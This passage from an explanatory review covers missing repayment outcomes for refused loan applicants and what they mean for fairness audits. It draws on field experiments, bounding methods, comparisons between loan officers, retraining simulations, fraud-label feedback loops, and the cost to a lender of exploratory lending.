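This gap, too, is only a rough measure of the hidden difference. The marginal applicants probably had worse files, which would explain some of the gap. But branch staff chose which of the 325 to approve and presumably picked those who seemed safest, so the other marginal applicants might have repaid less often. The experiment also has no outcomes for the 705 clear refusals.

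Karlan and Zinman's study shows that applicants just below a lender's standard can be nearly as reliable as those above it. They estimate that loans to these applicants made a profit, though a smaller one than ordinary loans. Monedo's random sample covers a much wider range of applicants, and the refused applicants in it were much worse risks on average. Together, the studies suggest that refused applicants close to the cut-off are a poor guide to those far below it. Both lenders made small loans with high default rates, so the results may not apply to a bank whose borrowers nearly all repay.

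### Missing results by protected group

Checking equal opportunity requires knowing how refused applicants in each protected group would repay. Kozodoi and colleagues compare training methods by accuracy and profit for all applicants together. Karlan and Zinman report later borrowing and well-being separately for men and women, but they compare repayment between marginal and ordinary loans, and profits between applicants with high and low credit scores.

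*Expanding Microenterprise Credit Access* (Karlan and Zinman, 2010) describes a second experiment, in which a lender in Manila used credit scoring to randomly assign loans to small-business owners on the margin of approval. In an earlier version of the paper, Karlan and Zinman (2009) found that the loans had stronger effects on the lives of men and people with higher incomes. These findings don't show whether refused women would have repaid more or less often than approved women with the same records.

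These experiments show what happened when lenders approved people they would normally refuse, but not whether the hidden difference is larger for some groups than for others. A lender that already approves a random sample of applicants, as Monedo did, would only need to know or estimate each applicant's group to find out, although it would need a larger sample to study small groups.

### What a lender can say about the gap without the assumption

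A lender that assumes nothing about refused applicants can calculate a range for the equal opportunity gap. In the running example, its approval rate among creditworthy applicants could be anywhere from 57% to 100% in group A and from 29% to 100% in group B. The true gap, A minus B, is about 30 points, but the lender can only tell that it is between 57 − 100 = −43 points and 100 − 29 = +71 points.

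Rambachan and colleagues narrow such ranges by limiting the hidden difference without assuming that it is zero. Their method starts from the fact that

P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*, *D* = 1) + P(*D* = 0 | *X* = *x*) × δ(*x*)

The repayment rate for all applicants of a given type equals the rate among approved applicants plus the product of the hidden difference and the share refused. The hidden difference therefore matters most for the types of applicant that a lender usually refuses. Suppose 10% of self-employed borrowers default, and the lender assumes that refused applicants with the same records are between one and two times as likely to default. If the lender refused a tenth of self-employed applicants, the default rate for all of them would be between 10% and 11%. If it refused nine-tenths, the range would be 10% to 19%.

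The same approach works for the gap between groups. Suppose the lender in the running example correctly predicts that 40% of refused applicants in group A and 45% in group B would have repaid. It doesn't know that its predictions are correct, so it tries several limits on how far the true rates might be from them.

| Assumption about refused applicants | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
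|---|---|---|
| None | −43 | +71 |
| They repay no more often than predicted | −23 | +53 |
| Within 20 points of the prediction | +7 | +49 |
| Within 10 points of the prediction | +19 | +39 |
| Exactly as predicted | +30 | +30 |

Many lenders would find the second row plausible because they expect rejected applicants to be riskier than their records suggest. That assumption alone isn't enough to determine which group has the lower approval rate. Limiting the difference between rejected and approved applicants with the same records to 20 points in either direction is enough, but the gap between the groups could still be anywhere from small to very large.

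The gap in this example could disappear only if the predictions were off by about 25 points, too low for group A and too high for group B. Rambachan and colleagues call this size of error the "breakdown" level. A lender and its critics can then debate whether an error that large is plausible.

The direction of the errors matters as much as their size. If the true rates were 25 points below the predictions in both groups, the gap would be 23 points, and if they were 25 points above in both, it would be 31. So a hidden difference that is similar across groups affects this audit fairly little, but one that runs in opposite directions could reverse its conclusion. This is why the lack of repayment results by protected group matters so much.

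Rambachan and colleagues applied their method to personal loan applications at a large Australian bank. If rejected applicants would have defaulted at the same rate as approved ones with the same records, the bank's benchmark risk score predicted default more accurately for higher-income applicants than for lower-income ones. They then calculated how large the gap between those default rates would have to be for this income disparity to disappear among all applicants. Changing the assumed limit on the gap also considerably changed which applicants a model labeled as high or low risk.

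A lender can't tell from its data which limit is right, so it has to justify its choice in some other way. It could use a related outcome that it can see for everyone, such as whether applicants defaulted on a credit card. Suppose that among approved applicants of some type, credit card default and loan default match for 95% of people. If the match is equally good among refused applicants of that type, and 20% of them defaulted on their cards, then between 15% and 25% would have defaulted on the loan. The lender still has to assume that the match is equally good in both groups, but this may be easier to defend than assuming a limit directly.

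Rambachan and colleagues also assume overlap, meaning that some applicants with any given record are approved. Under a strict cut-off, rejected applicants have no approved counterparts with the same records, so their outcomes have to be extrapolated from a model. A limit on the hidden difference then has to cover errors in the model's formula as well as anything missing from the files.

### How easily fairness measures change

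Fawkes and colleagues studied how fast such ranges widen as data go missing. They trained three types of model on 14 standard datasets to satisfy different fairness measures, then calculated the largest gap that could exist if the data left out a given share of the population. Even small omissions could make a fairness check nearly meaningless. In the Adult census data, if up to 5% of people were missing and up to 5% of outcomes were wrong, the gap in equalized odds could be as large as the measure allows.

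Demographic parity was the most robust measure. Equalized odds was less robust than either error rate it combines, because it takes the worse of the two. Predictive parity, which compares repayment rates among the people a model approves, was the least robust.

A lender has application files for the people it refused, so it can calculate demographic parity exactly, and Fawkes and colleagues note that such information would narrow the ranges for other measures. Predictive parity also isn't fragile when a lender checks its current rule, because everyone the rule approved has a repayment record. It becomes uncertain when the lender tests a new model that would approve people it used to refuse. But a lender is usually missing far more than 5% of outcomes, and in the running example it lacks them for 55% of applicants.

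Fawkes and colleagues advise analysts to start with as few assumptions as possible and then add more, to see which ones produce the result. An auditor who started from the bottom row of the table above would report a gap of 30 points without showing how much of it depended on the lender's predictions.

### Comparing loan officers

Differences between loan officers can narrow the range without assuming any limit on the hidden difference. A more lenient officer might have approved an applicant whom another refused. If the lender assigns applications to officers at random, every officer sees the same mix of people on average, including in ways the files don't record. Outcomes on the lenient officer's loans then provide some information about the people the others refused.

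Chen, Li and Mao (2023), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, work out the narrowest range that this reasoning allows. For applicants with the same features, the share who would repay must be

- at least the share who borrowed from any one officer and repaid
- at most 100% minus the share who borrowed from any one officer and defaulted.

The lender can use the highest of the lower limits and the lowest of the upper ones, even if they come from different officers.

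Suppose the lender in the running example has ten loan officers, and the percentages below have no sampling error. The most lenient officer approves 80% of applicants in group A, of whom 66 percentage points repay and 14 default, so between 66% and 86% of group A would repay if approved. The same officer approves 60% of group B, with 52 points repaying and 8 defaulting, which gives a range of 52% to 92%. Since the lender has 540 repaid loans in group A and 285 in group B, these ranges put the equal opportunity gap between +8 and +51 points. The lender therefore knows that group B has the lower approval rate among applicants who would repay, without assuming that rejection is ignorable.

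Loan outcomes from a less lenient officer can narrow the range further if that officer made different mistakes. If another officer lent to riskier people in group A, and 22% of all the group A applicants that officer saw received loans and defaulted, then at most 78% of the group would repay. That raises the smallest possible gap from 8 points to 14.

Chen and colleagues also show what a lender would need to assume to get a single answer instead of a range. With two officers, the formula is

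share who would repay = (difference in the share repaid) / (difference in the share approved)

Suppose a strict officer approves 50% of group A, and 47% of the group are approved and repay. For the most lenient officer, those figures are 80% and 66%. Comparing the two officers gives an estimated repayment rate for the whole group of (66 − 47) / (80 − 50), or 63%, but the true rate is 70%. The estimate is too low because the formula measures repayment only among the extra people the lenient officer approved, who were worse risks than the group as a whole. It would be right if the unrecorded information that affects repayment were unrelated to how much the officers disagreed. Here the lender could tell that this condition fails, because it already knows that at least 66% of the group would repay, which is more than the estimate. Usually it couldn't tell, and Chen and colleagues say the condition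 is often implausible.

One experiment tested both approaches on 10,459 home loans with known outcomes. Each application was assigned at random to one of ten simulated loan officers, who decided partly on information withheld from the models. The outcomes of the refused applications were then hidden. A model trained to limit its worst possible error within the range was more accurate than one trained on approved loans alone, and its advantage grew as the officers relied more on the withheld information. It was also more accurate than the model based on the exact formula, even when that formula's condition held, probably because the ratio is hard to estimate. The experiment measured accuracy, not fairness, and real loan officers may differ less from one another than the simulated ones did.

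Lenders also rarely assign applications completely at random. Applicants choose a branch, and managers may send difficult cases to experienced staff, so officers see different kinds of applicants. If officers can also set interest rates, a borrower's chance of repaying will depend on who handled her application, and comparing officers will no longer be valid. Each officer may have made few loans to members of a small group, which makes the limits imprecise for the people an audit is often meant to protect.

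A fully automated lender has no loan officers to compare. It could create similar differences in strictness by randomly assigning applicants to models with different cut-offs, but this would be exploration, because some applicants would get loans that the strictest model would refuse.

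## Whether fairness constraints hold up over repeated retraining

A fairness constraint that works in a lender's first round of decisions may stop working once the lender retrains its model on data shaped by those decisions. In a lending simulation that combined missing outcomes with repeated updates, equal opportunity constraints calculated on data from approved applicants only had almost no effect. The same kind of constraint worked when the lender could see every outcome, or when it inferred the missing ones and approved extra applicants to keep its inferences accurate.

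The evidence on repeated retraining comes from simulations. Valdrighi and colleagues explain in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that historical data can't show how a population would have responded to a new policy. They therefore take a starting population from real data and write their own rules for how it changes. Other researchers use real applications and simulate only the retraining. None of these experiments follows a real lender as it retrains its model under a fairness constraint. They can show how a constraint might fail, but not how large the resulting gap would be at a particular bank.

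### An equal opportunity target with missing outcomes

In the lending simulation in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, each applicant has a credit score from 1 to 10, and people with higher scores are more likely to repay. A borrower's score rises by one if she repays and falls by one if she defaults, while a refused applicant's score stays the same. The starting scores come from FICO data. Half the applicants are Black and half are white, and almost half of the Black applicants start with a score of 1 or 2. The lender gains 0.2 on a repaid loan and loses 0.8 on a default, so it breaks even at an 80% chance of repayment.

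The lender uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy by trial and error to increase total reward over time. It updates the policy after every 2,048 decisions, about 244 times in all. Valdrighi and colleagues then ran each trained policy for another 10,000 steps without updating it and measured the true equal opportunity gap, which the lender was supposed to keep within five percentage points. The data loop therefore runs only during training, while the applicant loop continues afterwards.

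The researchers compared their own method, SELLF, with one that only maximizes profit (PPO) and three that also limit unfairness. Two of these three, POCAR and ELBERT, were designed for long-term fairness, and FOCOPS is a general method for learning under constraints. All three measured fairness on approved applicants only. A second version of POCAR was given the true gap, which includes the outcomes of refused applicants. Profit in the table is the lender's gain on its starting balance of 1,000.

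| Method | Outcomes used to measure fairness | True gap (points) | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | None | 38 | 625 |
| POCAR | Approved only | 37 | 627 |
| FOCOPS | Approved only | 41 | 627 |
| ELBERT | Approved only | 30 | 630 |
| POCAR with full information | Everyone's | 5 | 157 |
| SELLF | Approved, plus inferred outcomes | 3 | 246 |
| SELLF with a minimum score | Approved, plus inferred outcomes | 5 | 326 |

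With approved-only data, the three constrained methods behaved much like the one without a fairness constraint. The equal opportunity gap measured on approved applicants is always zero, so this data never showed a violation. The differences among the first four rows may be due to chance, because the researchers trained each method only once.

The two versions of POCAR show that missing outcomes caused this failure. They use the same algorithm on the same changing population, but the version with full information reduced the gap from 37 points to 5. If changing credit scores had caused the failure, the version with full information should have failed too.

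### How SELLF works

SELLF combines a fairness constraint with inferred outcomes and exploration. It has three main parts:

1. A second model predicts how likely each refused applicant was to repay, and SELLF draws an outcome at random with that probability. The model learns from approved loans, reweighted to resemble the whole population.
2. SELLF measures the gap using real outcomes for approved applicants and inferred ones for the rest. It penalizes the policy whenever this measured gap exceeds half the target, here 2.5 points, to leave room for errors in the inferred outcomes.
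3. It adds a penalty that grows as refused applicants become less like those the lender has approved.

The third part encourages exploration. For each kind of applicant in a group, SELLF calculates a weight:

*w* = share of refused applicants who are of this kind / share of approved applicants who are of this kind

The penalty depends on the average squared weight among approved applicants. Suppose self-employed people make up 50% of a group's refused applicants but only 5% of its approved ones. Their weight is 10, the weight for salaried people is about 0.5, and the average squared weight is 5.3. If the lender approves more self-employed people, so that they make up 40% of refusals and 25% of approvals, the average falls to 1.1. The lowest possible value is 1, which occurs when refused and approved applicants have the same mix.

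SELLF multiplies this average by the group's refusal rate, because inferred outcomes matter more when the lender refuses more people. Refusing fewer people or approving a wider range of applicants can lower the penalty. Applicants approved under any earlier policy also count as approved, so past exploration can still lower the penalty.

Valdrighi and colleagues varied the strength of this penalty in runs that used accuracy parity, which requires the lender to be right equally often about each group. Without the penalty, the largest weight in the disadvantaged group rose above 150, compared with about 10 in the other group. The measured gap also drifted away from the true one. A moderate penalty kept the two close. With the strongest penalty they tried, the lender approved so many people that the true gap was larger than with any weaker setting.

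The theory behind SELLF requires overlap, meaning that every applicant must have some chance of approval. The version with a minimum score breaks this condition by rejecting everyone whose chance of approval under the policy is below 25%. It still met the five-point target and earned more than the standard version. This suggests that mild failures of overlap may be tolerable, although the simulation has only ten possible scores, which makes it easy to extrapolate from one score to the next.

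### What SELLF costs and where it fails

SELLF earned about 60% less profit than the method that only maximized profit, and the version with a minimum score earned about half as much as that method. These losses are large, but they depend on the simulation's population and its high cost of default.

The lender with full information did even worse, giving up about three-quarters of the profit. Valdrighi and colleagues link SELLF's higher reward to its higher approval rate and greater willingness to accept risk. They also tried only 12 combinations of settings for each of the two methods. Full information should not make a lender poorer, so this result probably reflects the limits of the training algorithm and doesn't mean that missing outcomes are good for profit.

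SELLF did less well on other fairness measures. For accuracy parity, the profit-only lender had a true gap of 4 points and met the target without a fairness constraint, because accurate predictions raise its profit. SELLF's gap was 7 points overall and rose from 5 to 8 as the simulation ran. Its extra approvals probably included people who defaulted, and these counted as mistakes.

No method improved qualification parity, which requires the two groups to be equally likely to repay. The gap stayed at about 42 points even for the method with full information, which could see the missing outcomes. The obstacle was the applicant loop. Applicants in the lowest score bands were more likely to default than to repay, so lending to them tended to lower their scores.

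A policy can also have a small fairness gap and still be useless. In a separate simulation of bail decisions, FOCOPS and the minimum-score version of SELLF both reached an equal opportunity gap of zero by releasing nobody.

SELLF would also be hard to use in practice because it learns from its own decisions. Training took 500,000 simulated decisions, but a real lender would have to make the early, unfair decisions about real people. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that this may be infeasible where the consequences are serious, and propose adapting the method to learn from past data.

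### Four hundred rounds of retraining under a fixed cut-off

Many lenders retrain a prediction model and apply a fixed cut-off, a setup SELLF can't handle. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues simulate such a lender. The lender receives 100,000 applicants each round, fits a logistic regression, approves everyone with at least a 50% predicted chance of repaying, and repeats this 400 times. The model uses credit score and race, and 12% of the applicants are Black.

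The applicants' credit scores, which start between 0 and 100, respond to the model. If *α* is an applicant's true chance of repaying and *p* is the lender's prediction, then in the main experiment

change in score = 50 × (*α* − 0.5) × *p*

An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying and a predicted chance of 90% gains 13.5 points. One with a 30% chance and a predicted chance of 40% loses 4 points, even though the lender refuses her. Because refused applicants can lose points this way, the applicant loop is simpler than in real lending, where a refusal and a defaulted loan affect a credit score differently.

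The lender adds a penalty to its training objective to encourage demographic parity. The penalty depends on the model's scores for all applicants, not on repayment, so missing outcomes can't distort it. They can still distort the rest of the objective, which depends on who repays.

### Training on the worst plausible outcome

Valdrighi and colleagues assign each refused applicant a range for the chance of repayment, from *l* to *u*, instead of guessing a single outcome. They then train the model to perform reasonably well across the whole range.

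Suppose the model's error for a refused applicant would be *e*₁ if she repaid and *e*₀ if she defaulted. If her chance of repaying is *α*, the expected error is

*e*₀ + *α*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)

The expected error is linear in *α*, so it is largest at one end of the range. Suppose an applicant's true chance of repaying is between 10% and 30%. If the model predicts 5%, the expected error is largest when the true chance is 30%, and if it predicts 60%, when the true chance is 10%.

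Switching abruptly between the two ends would make the model harder to train, so the method uses a smooth formula that is always at least as large as the worst case:

worst-case loss = *e*₀ + log(e^(*l*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)) + e^(*u*(*e*₁ − *e*₀)))

The lender uses this formula for refused applicants and the ordinary prediction error for approved ones. For a refused applicant with a range of 10% to 30%, the formula gives its lowest value when the model predicts about 21%. If the lender knows nothing and uses a range of 0% to 100%, the best prediction is 50%.

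The earlier example in which every applicant would have repaid shows why this helps. Retraining on approved loans cut the predicted chance of repayment to 0.7% for the 90% of applicants who were refused. Under the worst-case loss with a range of 0% to 100%, this prediction would instead settle at about 47%. The lender would still refuse all of these applicants, but its prediction would be much closer to their true repayment rate of 100%.

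A narrower range would fix the decisions too. Suppose the lender knows that the chance of repayment changes by at most 10 percentage points for each unit of *x*, the one feature in that example. Approved applicants have *x* = 1 and all repay. Refused applicants have *x* = −1, two units away, so at least 80% of them would repay. With a range of 80% to 100%, the worst-case loss raises the prediction for them to 50%, just enough for approval, so the lender approves everyone.

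Valdrighi and colleagues narrow the ranges in the same way in their lending simulation. They compare each refused applicant with approved applicants from all earlier rounds and assume a limit on how much the chance of repayment can differ between similar people. The average range for refused applicants quickly narrowed to about ten percentage points, and by the end it ran from about 16% to 24%.

### How the retraining methods compare

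The experiment's benchmark is the full-information solution, the model a lender reaches if it sees every outcome and retrains until the model stops changing. For each method, the researchers measured how far the coefficients ended up from this solution, the prediction error on all applicants, and the gap between groups.

| Retraining method | Treatment of refused applicants | Loss and gap among all applicants | Distance from the full-information solution |
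|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case loss | Uses a range of outcomes | Close to the benchmark | Smallest, about 0.21 |
| Chang and Wiens's repeated imputation | Fills in outcomes with the model's predictions | Matched the benchmark when scores responded more strongly | Larger |
| Latest approved loans | Leaves them out | Higher loss | Larger |
| Approved loans from the last three rounds | Leaves them out | Almost the same as using the latest loans | Larger |
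| Doubly robust estimate | Fills in outcomes and corrects the predictions | Very high loss and gap | Never settled |

Retraining on three rounds of approved loans instead of one barely helped, because those rounds left out many of the same applicants. The benchmark lender faced the same changing population and used the same fairness penalty, so the weaker results in the table come from missing outcomes.

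The doubly robust method probably failed because it needs overlap, which a fixed cut-off rules out. To run the method at all, Valdrighi and colleagues used the predicted chance of repayment in place of the chance of approval. The result is evidence against using the method with a strict cut-off, but not against using it where overlap holds.

A greater distance from the full-information solution doesn't always mean worse decisions. Repeated imputation matched the benchmark's performance in two sets of runs despite ending up farther away. The worst-case method's loss also stayed at 0.336 when the researchers deliberately used the wrong limit on how quickly repayment can change. Raising the limit by half increased the distance from 0.21 to 0.28, and halving it reduced the distance to 0.16. But if the limit is too low, some of the ranges may not include the true chance of repayment.

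The theory behind the worst-case method gives an upper bound on the distance in the long run:

distance ≤ *κ* / (1 − *η*)

*κ* is the most that a single worst-case update can differ from an update with full information. It shrinks when the lender refuses fewer people or has narrower ranges for them. *η*, which must be below 1, measures how strongly one model's effect on the population carries over to the next. If *κ* is 0.1, the long-run distance is at most 0.2 when *η* is 0.5 and at most 1 when *η* is 0.9. The applicant loop can therefore magnify errors that start with missing outcomes. The theorem shows only that the lender's model stays within this distance in the long run, not that it ever stops changing.

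The main experiment gave the lender the correct limit of 0.15, which a real lender wouldn't know. A lender with a fixed cut-off can't estimate the limit from approved loans, because repayment might change more sharply below the cut-off. The researchers suggest asking experts or approving some applicants at random. In their test, the average estimate was 0.46 with 200 random approvals, 0.29 with 2,000 and 0.21 with 10,000. The estimates are too high partly because they are deliberately cautious. Using the estimate from 2,000 approvals raised the loss by only 0.001 but increased the distance to 0.36. A method that avoids exploration in its everyday decisions may therefore still need a few thousand exploratory loans at the start.

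### Why demographic parity can coexist with a bad model

A constraint that needs no repayment data can be correct in every round while the model beneath it gets worse. In the 400-round experiment, the penalty is proportional to the square of the difference between the two groups' average model scores. Since the model uses only credit score, race and a constant, that difference is

(weight on credit score) × (difference in average credit score) + (weight on race)

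The lender can make the fairness penalty zero with any weight on credit score by adjusting the weight on race. Suppose white applicants have an average credit score of 60 and Black applicants an average of 40. If the weight on credit score is 0.05, adding 1 to every Black applicant's model score makes the two groups' average model scores equal. If the lender wrongly sets the weight at 0.01 because it sees only approved applicants' outcomes, adding 0.2 makes them equal. The fairness penalty is zero in both cases, but the second model barely distinguishes safe borrowers from risky ones.

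The lender can learn the right weight on credit score only from the prediction part of the objective, and missing outcomes distort that part. Demographic parity may still prevent a large fall in a group's approvals. But the lender may reject applicants in that group who would have repaid and approve others who default, which can damage the defaulters' credit scores.

The penalty also doesn't guarantee equal approval rates. Suppose everyone in one group has a 52.5% predicted chance of repayment, while half of the other group has a 90% chance and half has a 12% chance. The two groups' average model scores, which use a different scale from the probabilities, are almost equal. With a 50% cut-off, the lender approves all of the first group but only half of the second. Valdrighi and colleagues report the gap in average predicted chances of repayment, which would be only about 1.5 percentage points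 in this example. A small gap in their experiment is therefore weaker evidence of fairness than equal approval rates would be.

### Treating refusals as known outcomes

A lender can also feed its mistakes back into its data by recording every refused applicant as a defaulter, which replaces missing outcomes with wrong ones. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) studies this practice in fraud detection. When a bank blocks an online account application, it never learns whether the application was fraudulent, but banks commonly use blocked applications as examples of fraud when they train the next model.

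If a lender records every applicant it blocks as a fraud, honest people can quickly outnumber the real frauds in its records, because fraud is rare. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 applications, 100 of them fraudulent. Its model blocks 60 of the frauds and 5% of the honest applicants, or 495 people. The bank later discovers the 40 frauds it missed. Its records now contain 595 supposed frauds, 83% of whom are honest people. A model retrained on these records will learn to block applicants like them.

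Pombal and colleagues used more than 500,000 real applications to a large retail bank, with a fraud rate of about 1%. They trained a model on three months of data, set its cut-off on the next month and tested it on the month after that. They then moved forward a month, relabeled as fraudulent everyone earlier models had flagged, and trained again, for four rounds in all. Because they had kept the original labels, they could compare what the bank would believe with what was true.

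In each round, the cut-off was set so that the model appeared to block 5% of honest applicants. By the last round, it was actually blocking about 30% of honest older applicants, up from 8% in the first. The bank's own figures would not have shown this, because people wrongly blocked in earlier rounds were counted as frauds, which made blocking similar people look correct.

The researchers then tried a fairness constraint. They set separate cut-offs for younger and older applicants so that, according to the bank's records, the same share of honest people was blocked in each group. The true gap between the groups still tended to widen as wrong labels accumulated. Dropping older training data brought the bank's figures closer to the truth but seemed to widen the gap. The applications came from a fixed historical dataset, so the growing errors arose mainly from the data loop, not from applicants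 responding to the model.

In a separate test, the same researchers simulated fraudsters who changed their behavior to avoid detection. The models that had performed best on past data were then neither the most accurate nor the fairest. Correcting the labels of blocked applications would not have prevented this, because the applicants' behavior had changed.

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, tested a more extreme case using images instead of loans, in which each model learns only from the previous model's labels. In two datasets of colored digits, where color stood in for group membership, accuracy fell by 10 to 15% over 40 generations of models. Gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds grew, by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 in one dataset.

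When Wyllie and colleagues instead checked each model against its predecessor's labels, accuracy was nearly 100% and the equalized odds gap was about zero. A lender would face the same problem if it filled in missing outcomes with one model's predictions and then judged the next model against them. Each model's predictions could match the previous model's almost perfectly while both drifted further from the true outcomes.

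Lenders see real outcomes for the people they approve, which should slow the decline. Wyllie and colleagues got much better performance when they trained on an even mixture of original and model-produced data than when they used model-produced data alone. But their original data hadn't passed through a lender's approval process. A lender's real outcomes all come from approved applicants, so they may do little to correct errors about people the lender always refuses.

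They also tried choosing training examples so that each combination of group and label appeared about equally often. This reduced unfairness in three of the four image datasets, though in one of those the equalized odds gap began to rise after about 15 generations. It didn't help in the fourth, a set of faces labeled with seven racial categories, because the system that generated the training images produced too few usable examples of most categories. Rebalancing has the same limit in lending, because it can only give more weight to examples the lender already has.

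### When applicants change or leave

Other simulations run for many rounds without hiding refused applicants' outcomes, so their results depend on how applicants respond. *FairSense* (She, Biswas and colleagues, 2025) simulated 768 lending setups, varying how much a default cost the bank and how much repayments and defaults changed credit scores. It compared a lender that equalized opportunity with one that maximized profit. The choice of policy explained about 77% of the variation in how much the approval-rate gap grew, and the gap grew less under the profit-maximizing lender.

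The lender was trying to satisfy equal opportunity, but She and colleagues judged it by demographic parity, so the result doesn't show that the equal opportunity constraint failed at its own task. They also measured the largest increase in the gap since the start, so a policy that began with a small gap could look worse than one that began with a large gap and kept it. Still, the simulation shows that one measure of fairness can worsen while a lender pursues another.

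Constraints can also affect who keeps applying. *Long-term Effects of Fairness Metrics on Population Dynamics*, by Dankloff, Yuan and colleagues, simulates applicants who may stop dealing with a bank that seems unfair. An applicant who could have repaid leaves after two refusals in a row. She also leaves after a single refusal if, among her ten contacts, members of her own group are refused more often than others. Correctly refused applicants leave too.

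Equal opportunity and demographic parity both helped keep the protected group in the market at first. After one round with no constraint, the share of people still applying was almost 27 percentage points lower in the protected group than in the other group. Under equal opportunity, it was about 4 points lower. Demographic parity overcorrected, leaving the share about 9 points higher in the protected group. But by the fifth round, most people had left under every policy, and the researchers' measure of long-term unfairness was 0.24 without a constraint, 0.33 under equal opportunity and 0.61 under demographic parity.

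The unconstrained lender scored better on long-term fairness partly because some people left the simulation. When Dankloff and colleagues kept everyone in, the lender's long-term unfairness was higher. An audit of only the remaining applicants could therefore show an improvement because badly treated people had left, even if the lender treated applicants no better.

A fourth policy scored only 0.05 on long-term unfairness. It was trained to make an applicant's future chance of approval independent of group, which is close to what this score measures, so it had an advantage over policies trained with other constraints. The simulation used invented data and fixed rules for when applicants leave, so its numbers are not forecasts for a real bank. In practice, leaving could also worsen the data loop, because the bank gets no applications or repayment records from people who stop applying.

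### Several lenders in the same market

People refused by one bank can try another, so the gap between groups at one lender may differ from the gap across the market. In *Systemic Fairness*, Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad (2023) simulated 1,000 people, half of them in a protected group with lower starting scores. In each of 50 rounds, 100 people applied for loans. Repaying raised a person's chance of repaying in future by five percentage points, and defaulting lowered it by five.

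With two lenders, more creditworthy people could get a loan from at least one of them. The equal opportunity gap across the market was smaller than it would have been with either lender alone. The gap also narrowed over time, because repayment and default pushed people's scores apart and made creditworthy applicants easier to identify.

The benefit depended on people being able to apply to many lenders. In a larger simulation with 20 lenders, Ray and colleagues let members of the protected group apply to only three, chosen at random, while everyone else applied to all 20, and the gap widened. It narrowed again when members of the protected group chose their three from the more lenient half of the market, but widened slightly if those lenders' higher interest rates made default more likely.

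This simulation included no retraining, unobserved outcomes or fairness constraints, so its results come only from changing applicants and differences between lenders. Having a second lender helped partly because either lender could approve a good applicant whom the other had missed. Real lenders that retrain on similar data from approved applicants only might make the same mistakes about the same people, and applying to a second lender would then help those people less.

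## Whether lenders can afford the remedies and the law allows them

Lending to a random share of refused applicants can cost a lender more than it earns on all its other loans, although lending to people just below the cut-off costs it much less. US law also restricts remedies that use race, sex or another protected characteristic to decide who gets a loan.

### An exploration budget

The lender in the running example makes $75,000 on its 900 ordinary loans. The 825 borrowers who repay earn it $500 each, and the 75 who default cost it $4,500 each. Suppose it also lends to a random tenth of the people it refuses, as in the earlier exploration example. Of these 110 borrowers, 48 repay and 62 default. The lender loses $255,000 on them, more than three times its profit on the ordinary loans.

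The table compares this plan with two cheaper ones. In the first, the lender lends to 110 applicants just below the cut-off, and 94 repay. In the second, it keeps the random tenth but lends each person $500 instead of $5,000, and the same 48 people repay. The last row uses the credit score changes that Liu and colleagues assumed (+75 for repaying, −150 for defaulting).

| | Random tenth of refused applicants | Applicants just below the cut-off | Random tenth, $500 loans |
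|---|---|---|---|
| Loans made and outcomes gained | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| Extra defaults | 62 | 16 | 62 |
| Lender's loss | $255,000 | $25,000 | $25,500 |
| Loss per outcome | $2,318 | $227 | $232 |
| Average change in borrowers' scores | −52 | +42 | −52 |

An exploratory $5,000 loan costs the lender an average of $5,000 × (0.9 − *p*), where *p* is the borrower's chance of repaying. The cost is $250 if that chance is 85% and $2,250 if it is 45%. If the lender has underestimated a borrower whose true chance is 94%, the loan earns an average of $200. Exploration is therefore expensive mainly when the lender was right to refuse the applicant.

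The cheaper plans also give lenders less useful information. Lenders learn little from the first about people far below the cut-off, and a borrower who repays $500 under the second might have defaulted on the $5,000 she asked for.

The lender recovers its spending only if it finds profitable applicants whom it has been wrongly rejecting. Suppose it refuses people in ten occupations, and its model gives them all an 87% chance of repaying. The true figure is 94% for florists and 85% for the other nine occupations. If the lender approves 100 people in each occupation, it loses $225,000 on the nine and earns $20,000 on the florists, for a net loss of $205,000. If it then approves the 100 florists who apply each month, it earns $20,000 a month and recovers that loss in a little over ten months.

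Real lenders would wait longer for results, because it takes time to find out whether three-year loans will be repaid. A rival could also see the florists' good repayment records at a credit bureau and offer them loans without having paid for the experiment. If the lender had not underestimated any of the ten occupations, it would have spent $250,000 to learn that its refusals were correct.

### What exploration has cost real lenders

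Monedo, the German online lender, approved 1,967 applicants at random, which led to roughly 530 more bad loans than the same number of ordinary loans would have. Under Kozodoi and colleagues' assumptions about loan size and losses, the extra defaults would cost about $100,000.

The same researchers estimated that evaluating models with inferred outcomes was worth $29 per loan. If real outcomes from a random sample were worth at least as much, a lender would recover the $100,000 within about 3,400 more loans. This calculation is rough because it ignores interest and combines figures that the researchers produced for different purposes. But it suggests that a large lender of small sums could occasionally afford such a sample.

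The South African lender that Karlan and Zinman studied charged 200% a year, so it could profit from marginal applicants because the interest on repaid loans covered many defaults. The lender in the running example doesn't earn enough on repaid loans to cover as many defaults. Lenders that charge borrowers the most can therefore most easily afford exploration.

### Harm to borrowers and to people who stay refused

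The lender's loss doesn't include the harm to borrowers who default, about 1,300 people in Monedo's random sample. Besides damaged credit scores, they may face fees and debt collection.

An exploratory loan can still help borrowers on average. Karlan and Zinman found that marginal applicants in South Africa who were chosen for loans did better over the following 6 to 12 months than those not chosen. For example, they were more likely to keep their jobs and less likely to go hungry. But the experiment left out applicants whom staff considered clear refusals, who might have gained less or been harmed.

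Refusing applicants who would have repaid can also cost them money. The lender in the running example refuses 475 such applicants. If each borrowed elsewhere and paid $600 more in interest, they would pay an extra $285,000 in total, which is more than the lender would lose by exploring at random. The lender doesn't bear this cost, so if it considers only its own profit, it will explore less than would be best for the lender and applicants together.

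But this comparison overstates what one round of exploration achieves. That round gives loans to only 48 of the 475, and the other 427 will benefit later only if the new data help the lender tell them apart from people who would default. Only 43% of the refused applicants would repay, and the lender needs to find types of applicant among them who repay at least 90% of the time. If the application files contain nothing that distinguishes such applicants, the lender will have paid for the defaults without being able to approve anyone new.

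### How US lenders test their models

*The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026) is the first interview-based account of how US lenders look for discrimination in their models. The researchers, some of whom work at the nonprofit Upturn (unrelated to the lender Upstart), interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside specialists. The interviews took place before the 2026 rule changes and included nobody from smaller lenders.

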